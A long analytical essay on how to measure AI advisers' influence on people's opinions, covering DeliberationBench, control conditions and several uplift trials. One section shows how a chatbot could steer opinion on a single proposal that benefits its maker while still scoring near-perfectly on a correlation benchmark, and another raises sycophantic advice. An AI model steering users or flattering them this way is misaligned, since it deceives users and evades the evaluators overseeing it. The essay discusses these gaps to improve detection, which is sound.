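*DeliberationBench* takes its standard from four American polls that a Stanford lab ran between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in all. The 2019 poll supplied questions on taxes and benefits. The others covered climate and energy, democratic reform, and, in the Meta Community Forum, the rules for AI chatbots. The 65 proposals include monthly cash grants of $1,000 for every adult and a rule that chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default.

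The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies. Each participant was assigned one of 12 topics, rated the proposals on it from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek's V3.1. Unlike the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, they had no instructions to persuade anyone. Three quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. This control mattered because half of the topics concerned chatbots, and merely talking to a chatbot might change someone's view of how chatbots should behave.

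Conversations on the assigned topics lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of these participants said the chat had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the American policy questions and 1.30 points on the AI questions.

For each proposal, the main test compared the average shift in opinion in the chats with the average shift in the original poll. The two were positively related, with *p* = 0.02 for the policy questions and *p* = 0.01 for the AI questions. A *p*-value is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if no real link exists. In the control group, which talked about travel, the *p*-values were 0.46 and 0.26, so there was no evidence that those chats moved people in the direction of the polls.

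The chats and the polls affected disagreement differently. Hewitt and colleagues measured disagreement by the spread (standard deviation) of people's ratings and by the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican.

| Measure | Change in the polls | Change after AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinions | Fell by 0.13 | Rose by 0.11 on policy and 0.10 on AI |
| Gap between the parties | Fell by 0.31 (*p* = 0.02) | Rose by 0.03 (*p* = 0.71) |

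The chats did not bring people together, but the experiment doesn't establish that they drove people apart. The rise in the spread did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (*p* = 0.07), and the tiny increase in the gap between the parties could easily be due to chance.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though their analysis doesn't confirm this. Another possible explanation is that a chatbot isn't someone whose life a proposal would affect. Larry Diamond, one of the researchers behind America in One Room, told Stanford News that participants had begun "to see one another as human beings". According to the article, their attitudes shifted as they learned how a policy would affect other people in the room.

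The six models had similar effects. Their effects differed on one topic, emissions targets (*p* = 0.01), but with 12 topics tested, there is about an 11% chance of at least one result that strong by luck. Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable and gave GPT-5 significantly lower marks on most such measures, so their opinion of a chatbot was a poor guide to how much it influenced them.

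The researchers find the similarity between models reassuring because it suggests that no company's model was pulling users in a peculiar direction. It is less reassuring for people who hope that competing advisers will cancel out one another's mistakes. In the jury calculation, five advisers protected the panel only if they erred independently, and six models that push people in much the same direction may share their errors.

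### What a matching average can hide

The *p*-values show that there is probably a link between the chats and the polls, but not how strong it is or that the two processes work in the same way. Hewitt and colleagues accept this. A model could move people in the same direction as a poll by giving them bad arguments or only one side of the story. They therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether models leave people with accurate beliefs and present different viewpoints fairly, and not to train models to match the polls. They treat a correlation of zero or below as the warning sign and don't aim for a perfect match.

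A correlation across many proposals can also hide steering on one of them. The correlation between the polls' shifts *x* and the chatbot's shifts *y* is

*r* = cov(*x*, *y*) / (sd(*x*) × sd(*y*)),

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two vary together, and sd is the standard deviation. Suppose that the polls' shifts on 65 proposals average zero, with a standard deviation of half a point. A chatbot copies them exactly, except on one proposal that matters to its maker. The poll left opinion on that proposal unchanged, and the chatbot moves it by a full point. The covariance stays at 0.25, while the chatbot's standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 0.515. So

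*r* ≈ 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.515) ≈ 0.97.

An inspector who looked only at this figure would pass the chatbot with a near-perfect score. As a safeguard, Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining by hand any large difference on a single question. They think differences that benefit the model's maker may be especially worrying.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Polarization* that researchers should also ask whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom or moves everyone in parallel, which averages and spreads can miss. They measure this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of participants whose order stays the same minus the number whose order reverses, divided by the total number of pairs.

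Suppose three panel members rate plan B at 2, 5 and 8. If each rating rises by one point, to 3, 6 and 9, the rank correlation between the ratings before and after is 1. If the ratings instead change to 9, 6 and 3, it is −1. The final average and spread are the same in both cases, but in the second the strongest opponent and the strongest supporter have swapped places. A chatbot that gently nudged every user could therefore match a poll's average without producing any of the rethinking that the poll produced.

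### Who writes the briefing papers

Every stage of a deliberative poll depends on choices the participants don't make. Fishkin explains that an advisory committee with differing views sets the agenda and creates the briefing materials. Someone has to choose that committee, and the materials can only balance the sides it recognises. If its members are all totalists and critical-level theorists, the 101 citizens may read a fair paper about where to set the threshold and never read about the person-affecting view.

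Hewitt and colleagues admit that no process is free of bias and that experts can't select briefing materials from a neutral standpoint. They also point out that deliberative polling grew out of Western liberal democracy, and that people in Confucian or communitarian traditions may have different ideas about what influence is desirable. All their participants were American. These limits would be serious for a panel that speaks for humanity about the distant future.

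The people who run polls have one advantage over the makers of AI advisers, because bias in a poll is easier to find. The Stanford lab publishes its briefing materials, so a critic can point out a missing argument, whereas nobody can check a model's leanings simply by reading a document. Publishing the materials doesn't prevent bias, though.

Accepting a process in advance means accepting results that may be unwelcome. In a 2007 poll, citizens in Sofia, Bulgaria, deliberated about the Roma minority. The share who thought that the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, but the share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60% to 69%. Many readers will welcome the first change and feel uneasy about the second. Someone who treats the process as the standard must accept both, or find a fault in the process that affected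 only one of the questions. Anyone who accepts only the changes they like is judging the process's results by some other standard.

### The watch and the ice cream

"Why Idealize?" (2005), by David Enoch, raises this problem for theories of the ideal self, and Sobel sets out the argument at length. Enoch compares the idealised self to a watch. People put fresh batteries in a watch because it is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and nobody would have a reason to change the batteries. Similarly, a theorist who thinks that a person's desires make things good has no obvious reason to improve those desires first. The natural reason is that better desires track what is good, but that assumes there is already a fact about what is good.

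Organisers of a citizens' panel face the same choice. They may balance the briefing papers because balance helps people find the right answer about happy lives. The panel is then a way of measuring that answer, and they should replace it if an AI system turns out to be more accurate. Or they may think the panel's verdict is right because this process produced it. They then have to explain why this process has authority when a different one might have given a different verdict.

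Sobel replies that accuracy can justify improving people's desires without any prior fact about what is good. He imagines a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours and vary the serving order. They want the person to taste each flavour as it really is, and they don't need to know in advance which one should win. In the same way, someone who wants a thing under a false impression of it doesn't, in a sense, want that thing. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* is a reply to Sobel's defence.

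Sobel's answer gives organisers a good reason for accurate briefing papers. If citizens are choosing between two designs for a park, they should know what each would be like. His answer works less well for plans A and B. A film might show the members what a life at welfare 0.5 would be like, but Sobel defends his view as an account of what is good for the person who has the desires, and most of the people in plan A would be strangers who don't yet exist. Accuracy also doesn't explain why each member should have an equal chance to speak or why the sample should be random. Organisers can defend those features as fair or democratic, but these are moral commitments that some of the people whose views they want to measure may not share.

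### Ideal selves that disagree

In an essay on idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to improve a person's judgment. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which requires a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate machines and patterns of light. It can't explain their appeal to him, but it assures him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether the being has seen something precious or has become an alien, and whether that question has an answer.

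He gives several reasons for doubt. The order in which people meet ideas may affect where they end up, even if everyone eventually meets them all. If the panel would vote one way after hearing the totalist first and the other way after hearing the critical-level theorist first, good conditions have not settled the question. People's approval of a process afterwards is also weak evidence in its favour. Readers whom a novel had turned into egoists would think it had helped them see the truth, and successful brainwashing could have the same effect. Finally, there is always a more thorough process. If ten copies of a person reflecting for a thousand years is good, a hundred copies might be better, and nothing marks where to stop.

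Carlsmith allows that different processes might converge. Organisers could test this on a small scale by running three panels, each with a separate committee, set of papers and order of speakers. Yes votes of 58, 61 and 63 would suggest that the choice of process hardly mattered, since chance alone typically moves the total by about five votes. Votes of 38, 61 and 74 would show that whoever chose the committee strongly influenced the outcome. Even where processes disagree about the best option, they may all reject the same bad ones, which is a firmer finding than any single total.

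He concludes that an idealised self can advise people but can't bind them, because they still have to decide how much authority to give it. For the panel, this weakens the claim that a good process defines the right answer. The result of a well-run poll is then evidence about what people might think after more reflection, and the citizens can still ask whether to follow it.

### When the moderator is a machine

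The idea of a good process does not exclude AI. If an AI system gave accurate answers, treated opposing views fairly and left everyone an equal chance to speak, organisers would need a different kind of reason to refuse it, such as a worry about who controls it.

Some deliberative polls already use automated moderators. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Online Deliberation Platform* lists the 2021 poll on climate and energy among the events held on the platform. According to Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), an automated moderator runs the platform's conversations. It greets participants, who press a button when they want to speak. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an online, AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the effects that earlier polls achieved face to face. The 2021 poll supplied 962 of the 2,460 people behind *DeliberationBench*,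 so part of its human standard for judging AI came from discussions that a machine helped to run. A moderator that manages the queue has far less influence than an adviser that composes arguments, but the example shows that organisers can call a process good without keeping it free of AI.

*HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (The Stanford Daily, 2025) describes a newer system, which residents of Washington, DC, used to discuss AI in education. Participants first consider the topic alone. An AI agent then prompts them to reflect, the site shows them how other people's opinions are distributed, and the agent writes follow-up questions. A member of the team also mentions an AI moderator that writes a consensus statement. Fishkin's polls, by contrast, avoid seeking consensus and protect participants from pressure to follow the crowd. Supporters of either design could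 defend it as a good process, so the phrase "good process" doesn't tell organisers which one to use.

AI also makes it harder to balance a panel of experts. Two philosophers who disagree about population ethics usually believe the views they defend. If an organiser instead asks one chatbot to defend totalism and another to defend a critical-level view, both might tend to treat the same premises as obvious. This worry is more than theoretical, because the six models in the experiment had similar effects. The organisers of such a panel would have to show not only that each side gets equal time, but also that the sources are independent.

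### Good conditions and independent ones

A process can be good and still be useless for detecting steering. Suppose that a well-run panel without the adviser would produce *v* yes votes. The adviser adds *s* votes on the panel that uses it. If the same adviser also helps to write the briefing papers for the reference panel, it adds *s*′ votes there. The organisers then observe a gap of

(*v* + *s*) − (*v* + *s*′) = *s* − *s*′.

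If the adviser shifts both panels by 19 votes, comparing them shows no gap and the steering goes undetected, even if the papers are accurate and both panels are calm, informed and courteous. Comparison with a mediocre panel that the adviser never reached could reveal more, although the organisers would have to work out how much of the gap came from that panel's ignorance.

A gap does not prove steering either. Hewitt and colleagues think it would be wrong to penalise a model that had influenced people for the better when a poll had not. They suggest looking at how each process changed people's minds, which requires transcripts and judgment as well as the benchmark's score.

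The benchmark's 2019 and 2021 polls have the strongest claim to independence from AI, because they took place before ChatGPT existed and no such chatbot had shaped what the participants thought or what the experts told them. But these polls are going out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out questions on immigration and many other subjects because the relevant facts had changed within a few years, and they expect to need new polls for many of the 65 proposals soon. Participants in the new polls will include people who have used chatbots for years, and the experts may have prepared their answers with one.

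Holding polls and experiments for every new model would also be expensive. The researchers plan to develop simulated users, check them against real experiments, and recruit people only when the simulation shows something unusual. This could catch a crude change between model versions. It would work badly for steering that affects people but not simulated users, because the simulation would show nothing unusual and nobody would run the human experiment.

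## The baseline as a control condition

Organisers who use the good-process baseline must say what good conditions are. To find out what an AI adviser does to a panel, experimenters usually need only two groups that differ in whether they have the adviser and are otherwise alike. They call the group without it the control condition. On this view, "unassisted judgment" needs no natural zero, just as the Celsius scale doesn't. People chose to put zero at the freezing point of water, but a room that warms from 15 to 20 degrees has still warmed by five.

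The quantity they want is a difference:

effect of AI = outcome(AI, *B*) − outcome(no AI, *B*).

The outcome might be the share of members who vote yes, and *B* is the background resources, which must be the same in both terms. The second term is the closed-book ballot if *B* is empty, and the human-only panel if *B* contains books, discussion and experts. Someone can therefore accept that nobody thinks alone and still ask how much difference a chatbot makes.

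This definition is only as clear as the description of *B*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, gives researchers a model sentence for reporting results. The sentence has blanks for the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the comparison and the study period, and ends by stating that wider claims need more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit this sentence probably goes further than the study supports. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, asks for similar detail when reporting scores for how well people cope when an AI system starts giving bad advice. A score of 0.8 means little to a reader who doesn't know the baseline, the task, how the advice got worse and how long the study lasted.

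### A briefing book changes the answer

Suppose organisers run four sets of panels on the question of happy lives. One set has an AI adviser, one has a briefing book, one has both and one has neither.

| | No adviser | AI adviser | Effect of the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing book | 40% vote yes | 60% vote yes | +20 points |
| Briefing book | 55% vote yes | 58% vote yes | +3 points |

The adviser moves support by 20 points when members have no book and by 3 when they have one, and both figures are correct. The second effect may be smaller because the book already contains most of the arguments the adviser would have given. The comparison with a thermometer fails here because five degrees is the same amount of warming in a cold room and a hot one, whereas the adviser's effect depends on what else the members have.

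The smaller effect is also much harder to detect. If members vote independently, organisers need about 95 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and about 4,300 for a 3-point effect. But panel members talk to one another, so their votes are not independent, and the organisers would have to randomise whole panels and run many of them.

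Now suppose that the adviser also wrote the briefing book. The comparison between the panels with the book still shows only 3 points, because the adviser has influenced both. A third panel would reveal the rest. Suppose that it has no adviser, that it reads a book whose authors used no AI, and that 45% of its members vote yes. The AI's whole influence is then

58 − 45 = (58 − 55) + (55 − 45) = 3 + 10 = 13 points.

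Most of it came through the book. To find this out, the organisers had to know who wrote the book and find authors who hadn't used the adviser. Both will get harder as more writers use AI.

### Placebos and standard care

Medical researchers use more than one kind of control. In a placebo trial, the control group takes a dummy pill, and the comparison shows what the active ingredient does beyond the effects of time, attention and expectation. In a standard-care trial, the control group gets the existing treatment, and the comparison shows whether the new drug is better. If 30% of patients recover on a placebo, 50% on the old drug and 55% on the new one, the new drug's effect is 25 percentage points against the placebo and 5 against standard care.

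Neither a placebo group nor a standard-care group is in a natural state. Patients on a placebo see doctors, take pills and know that they are in a trial. Standard care varies between countries and decades, so a drug that beat it in 1980 might not beat it today. Doctors accept this because they usually know which question they are asking. A regulator may want to know whether a drug works at all, while a doctor treating a patient wants to know whether to switch treatments.

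For an AI adviser, standard care would be whatever the panel would otherwise have had, such as books and a visiting philosopher. The nearest thing to a placebo is a chatbot conversation on an unrelated topic, like the travel chats in *DeliberationBench*, which gives the control group the same kind of experience without any advice on the question.

A good placebo also hides from patients which group they are in. The comparison with medicine is weakest here, because panel members know whether they have an adviser. Members without one may give up, or try harder to prove that they can manage. Either reaction would change the gap between the panels for reasons unrelated to the quality of the adviser's arguments.

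Medical ethics also limits the use of placebos. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, researchers should normally test a new treatment against the best proven one, because patients shouldn't go without effective care for a cleaner comparison. The same reasoning could apply to a panel whose vote decides something. Taking away the members' books would isolate the adviser's effect, but it would leave them badly informed when they vote.

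### Essays with and without tools

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an MIT experiment with two control groups. It divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the participants were students from universities around Boston, who had 20 minutes to answer questions such as "should we always think before we speak?" The ChatGPT group could use no other source, the search group could use Google without its AI answers, and the third group could not go online. Each participant wrote three essays under their group's rule while wearing a cap of electrodes that recorded electrical activity in the brain.

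The people without tools had the strongest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain vary together. The search group came next, and the ChatGPT group had the weakest. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them a few minutes after writing them.

The choice of control matters more for some of these findings than for others. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that the search group quoted their essays about as well as the group with no tools (*p* = 1), so ChatGPT users did worse than both control groups. This counts against the idea that every outside tool weakens memory in proportion to how much it helps. Comparing ChatGPT only with no tools would not have shown whether the problem was AI or outside help in general.

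The comparison between ChatGPT and search does not fit the formula, however, because *B* differed between the two groups. Each group had only one of the tools, so the experiment measured the effect of replacing one with the other. To measure what ChatGPT adds for someone who already has Google, the researchers would have needed a fourth group with both.

In a fourth session, 18 participants changed conditions. Some who had written with ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had worked without tools from the start. This may be evidence that the effects of AI use carry over into later closed-book work. But these participants were writing on a topic they had already covered, which may make different demands on the brain. Stanković and colleagues suggest adding groups who keep the same tool and return to an old topic.

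*Your Brain on ChatGPT* is too small a study to support strong conclusions. The critics calculate that it needed about 159 participants, and some comparisons between essay topics rest on two to four essays per group. The paper also contradicts itself about which of the groups that switched quoted more accurately. Kosmyna told Scientific American that the results do not show that chatbots make people stupid, and that stronger connectivity can indicate inefficiency as well as engagement. On the project's website, the researchers call the work preliminary and warn that the findings may not apply to other tasks.

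The researchers' essay questions are closer to moral reflection than most tests of AI are. But for the citizens' panel, the larger gap is that a brain recording can't show whether ChatGPT changed the writers' views.

### Novices in a laboratory

A later trial matched its background resources much more carefully. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Participants worked alone in the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

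Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block the control group's access to AI search summaries and every chatbot they knew of. Both groups could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. The control group therefore models a person working alone with a good library, not a human-only panel, whose members may talk to one another and question an expert.

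AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the central sequence of three tasks. People succeeded most often at growing cells, which 68.8% of the chatbot group and 55.3% of the others managed, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had expected completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The models also date from mid-2025.

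Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Because YouTube was part of *B*, the trial provides little evidence about how much a chatbot would help somebody without videos.

Hong and colleagues could not hide group assignments from participants, but they did hide them from the people who judged the results. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped them, while participants with chatbots became less convinced that theirs had helped. Asking only the control group would have exaggerated what they were missing.

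Even with firewalls, four of the 76 people in the control group reported occasionally using AI for the study, though removing them changed none of the conclusions. Instructions alone are less effective. In the online experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), the researchers told the control group twice not to consult outside sources. They estimate that 13% used AI anyway, counting 6% for whom they had direct evidence and 7% who left the page during the task and whose text suddenly jumped in length.

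Such cheating shrinks the measured effect. If access to an adviser matters only because people use it, and it affects every user equally, then

measured effect = (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group) × true effect.

In that experiment the two shares differed by about 70 percentage points, so a true effect of 20 points would be measured as 14. The researchers call their estimates conservative, which is right if the goal is to show that AI helps. But underestimating the effect is dangerous when looking for steering, because it makes an adviser appear to steer people less than it does.

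AI can also reach a control group without anyone cheating. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that AI features in search engines and AI-written material online make control groups less clean, and that participants may use AI after hours.

### Experts with an AI coder

Some recent studies deliberately include AI in the control condition. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI models with human experts at designing machine learning experiments. To separate that skill from programming, it has the designer describe each experiment in words and a fixed AI coder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, write and run the program. Human experts got the same coder as the models and the same 40 hours of computing time on one chip, but they were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

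This study treats AI as a background resource for coding but doesn't allow it for design. The coder doesn't know whether it is working for a person or a model, so the experiment has some of the blinding that panels lack.

Jaffe and Sherburn express their results as a compute multiplier. If the experts' best attempt reaches a certain score after 40 hours of computing and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The human baseline depends on the researchers' choices. They recruited 24 experts, paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours on the relevant literature first, and had at least two attempt each task. They used the best attempt as the baseline, which is harder to beat than the average. They state that the multiplier can change with the tasks, the computing budget, the coder and the experts'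 skill.

Older models did so much worse than the experts that a direct comparison would have distinguished poorly between the models. So the researchers compared each model with GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 or the human experts, whichever was closest to it in release date. They then multiplied the ratios between these references to express every result in human units. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of a baseline with no natural zero. The experts supply the unit of measurement, which doesn't require anyone to believe that their way of working is the proper one.

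*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., November 2026) tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses, for example to check invoices or prepare slides. The researchers describe non-AI baselines as rare in this kind of research and present their human comparison as an effort to correct that, but they let the human participants use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, with Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours.

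The researchers then compared these people with agents built by Opus 4.8 working without them. Both sides had the same model, so the comparison comes close to

outcome(human, AI) − outcome(no human, AI),

in which AI is the background and the human is the thing under test. On the invoice task, people averaged 0.99 and the model 0.72. On slides, people averaged 0.54 and the model 0.70, and neither side was consistently ahead across the seven tasks. People did better at finding out what the client wanted. They drew out 83% of the requirements from a simulated client, and the best model drew out 65%.

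The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the model worked inside software the researchers wrote and the people worked with Claude Code. This difference can matter a lot, since the newer Opus 5 scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in the researchers' software with the same instructions to test and improve its work. Two attempts per task are also too few to say much about people in general.

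*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends that the people in a human baseline have the same tools as the AI systems they are compared with. According to the paper, researchers also have to decide test by test which tools to allow. A test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the system can look the events up. By the same reasoning, the panel's organisers could give every panel an AI moderator to manage the queue of speakers, but give only some panels an adviser. The difference between panels with and without an adviser would then measure the effect of advice.

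### The tasks that developers kept back

Most of these studies needed people willing to go without AI for at least part of the work, and such people are becoming harder to find. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. It began a second experiment that August, with 57 programmers who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task and compared the times.

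METR (2026) reported in February that it could no longer trust the results. When it surveyed the programmers, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer, who had been avoiding tasks that take AI two hours and a person twenty hours, explained, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Others declined to join the study, and one participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

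Withholding tasks from an experiment can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks. Sixty of them take 10 hours each without AI and 9 hours with it, and the other 40 take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 1,400 hours to 620, a saving of 56%. If the programmer withholds those 40 tasks, the experiment measures a fall from 600 hours to 540, a saving of 10%.

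In the second experiment, METR estimated that AI saved 18% of the time for returning programmers and 4% for new recruits, though the margins of error for both included no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, partly because a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 made working without AI less attractive. Some programmers also said that AI had changed which tasks they attempted and how good the finished work was, so the two conditions no longer differed only in speed.

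The no-AI condition is as easy to define as before, but the experimenter observes it only for the people who agree to work without AI and the tasks they submit. Members of the citizens' panel could not withhold tasks, since everyone answers the same question, but they could leave. Suppose that organisers randomly assign 202 citizens to two panels of 101. On the panel with the adviser, 64 members vote yes. On the panel without it, 45 would have voted yes if everyone had stayed, but 30 members leave when the organisers collect the phones, including 20 who would have voted yes. Of the remaining 71, 25 vote yes. The organisers would report a gap of 28 percentage points instead of the true 19, which would overstate the adviser's influence.

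METR is considering several new designs. It could run shorter and more intensive experiments with higher pay, give everyone fixed tasks, or assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would stop people choosing among tasks, but more of them would leave the study. METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of how people work, though METR (2026) later called surveys a flawed complement to other evidence because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. Higher pay is the simplest remedy for a panel. It would keep more of the reluctant members, but they might not try very hard.

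People who agree to work without AI may also have fallen out of practice. One programmer compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The same problem arises in medical trials where patients who already take a drug are randomly chosen to stop. They may feel worse than people who never started, which would make the drug look better than it is. Similarly, a panel of regular chatbot users who have just handed in their phones shows how people judge after losing access to chatbots. To learn how people judge when they have never used one, organisers need people who never have, and there are fewer of them every year.

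### Where the subtraction stops

Defining the baseline as one term of a subtraction makes it coherent, but doesn't give the no-AI result any special authority. The subtraction could equally be reversed to measure the effect of taking the adviser away. If organisers think the 40% who voted yes with neither adviser nor book show what citizens really believe, they need a separate argument for that.

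The formula also doesn't divide a judgment into a part that came from AI and a part that didn't. Members with both the book and the adviser voted yes 58% of the time, 18 points more than members with neither. If the adviser is counted first, it adds 20 points and the book then subtracts 2. If the book is counted first, it adds 15 and the adviser adds 3. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the two orders and assigns 11.5 points to the adviser and 6.5 to the book. This is a convention for dividing credit, and it doesn't measure how much of the citizens' view is their own.

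The most serious limit is that an effect measured with one set of background resources may not hold with another. An organiser who had tested the adviser only on panels with a briefing book would expect it to move a town meeting by 3 points, and would be badly wrong if the meeting had no book. Testing every combination is impractical. Five resources that a panel may or may not have give 32 possible backgrounds, and testing each with and without the adviser takes 64 conditions. At 4,300 people each, that is about 275,000 people.

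Organisers can still choose a sensible *B* if they know what decision the result is for. To decide whether to add an adviser to panels that already have books and experts, they should test it on such panels. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly argues that, in studies like Hong and colleagues', how much AI improves a person's abilities is not well defined until researchers specify who the person is, what they want and what resources they have. This approach works for a panel next spring but less well for a long reflection, because nobody knows what books, experts or news people will have in fifty years.

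The control can drift under a definition cited by McCaslin and colleagues, which measures a model's benefit against "status quo tools", such as internet search. Once chatbots are status quo tools, researchers who follow this definition will compare each new model with the last. If each year's model moves support for plan B two points further than its predecessor did, AI will have moved opinion by 20 points after ten years, but each annual test will have shown only 2.

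If the background stayed the same throughout, adding up the annual results would recover the 20 points, much as Jaffe and Sherburn link their three references. But each year's citizens will have grown up with more AI-written books and news than the previous year's. Each test would then measure its two points against a different *B*, and the sum would not be the difference between any two panels that anyone could convene.

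## Whether a line with no natural place can be justified

Organisers who treat the baseline as a control condition must decide which aids count as background. They can allow books and exclude chatbots, but a spell-checker, a machine translation or a page of search results could go either way, and nothing about the tools themselves settles the matter. Critics who call the resulting line arbitrary may mean that it could just as well be a little to one side, which can be true of a justified line, or that there is no good reason to have a line there at all, which would leave it unjustified.

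### Eighteenth birthdays

Most countries let people vote at 18. Nobody matures suddenly at that age, and Austria has let people vote at 16 since 2007. Lawmakers still have a good reason to set an age limit, because hardly any eight-year-olds understand an election and most 28-year-olds do.

Suppose people become ready to vote at ages spread evenly between 14 and 22. An age limit *c* misjudges someone who becomes ready at age *m* for |*m* − *c*| years, by keeping them out too long or letting them in too soon. For limits between 14 and 22, the average error in years is

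*E*(*c*) = ((*c* − 14)² + (22 − *c*)²) / 16.

The average person is misjudged for 2 years under a limit of 18 and 2.125 years under a limit of 17, a difference of about six weeks. Under a limit of 10, the average would be 8 years. The curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, so lawmakers can't say what makes 18 better than 17 years and 11 months, and they don't need to. If they gave the vote only to people whose surnames begin with A to M, moving the cut-off to N or P would not make the rule more sensible, because surnames have nothing to do with readiness.

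A crude cutoff that anyone can check is sometimes better than an accurate test that somebody has to administer. Someone who reaches voting age one day after an election can fairly complain that a near-identical neighbour could vote. Lawmakers could avoid this by testing each person's readiness, but then they would have to trust the examiners. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress stopped them in the 1960s.

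The panel's organisers can test how much the exact position of their line matters by running panels on both sides of it. If panels average 45 yes votes without a spell-checker and 46 with one, the organisers can put spell-checkers on either side. If the average rises from 45 to 60 when members can read AI summaries of search results, the organisers need to justify where they put the summaries.

### No gas

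People who have to follow a line also need to agree on it and to notice when someone crosses it. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth's main merit was that each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such solutions focal points. He used the same idea to explain why armies in the Second World War left poison gas off the battlefield entirely instead of using a little, since a rule of "no gas" avoids the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances.

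"No AI" has the same attraction, since members would keep arguing about a rule that allowed "modest" help from a chatbot. But a focal point works only while people can tell whether they are keeping to it. Many word processors, phones and search engines now have AI built in, so a member could break the rule without noticing.

FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, dropped a rule of this kind after one year. For 2026 it banned text written by language models, though authors could use them for grammar and fluency if they disclosed it. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, announce that authors may generate content with AI if they disclose it and take full responsibility. The organisers present this as a move towards the general policy of the ACM, the computing society behind the conference, so the change doesn't prove that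 the ban failed.

### Kerry's library books

The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr argues in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* that ordinary judgments about how well somebody reasons also depend on a line with no natural place. In one of her examples, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. At 5:40 she is still an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because only the second holds fixed the fact that she can't get there in time. Similarly, people ought never to forget their evidence, but someone who has forgotten some of it ought to believe what fits the rest.

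People who judge one another's reasoning excuse some mental limits, such as poor memory and slow arithmetic, but not others, such as wishful thinking or an inflated opinion of one's own driving. Carr looks for a principle behind this and doesn't find one. The principle can't be that people excuse limits everyone has, because many biases are as common as forgetfulness. It also can't be that they excuse limits no one can overcome, because people can train their memories and practise logic. She concludes that the border is blurry, that any sharp line could have been drawn elsewhere, and that convention or context decides where it goes.

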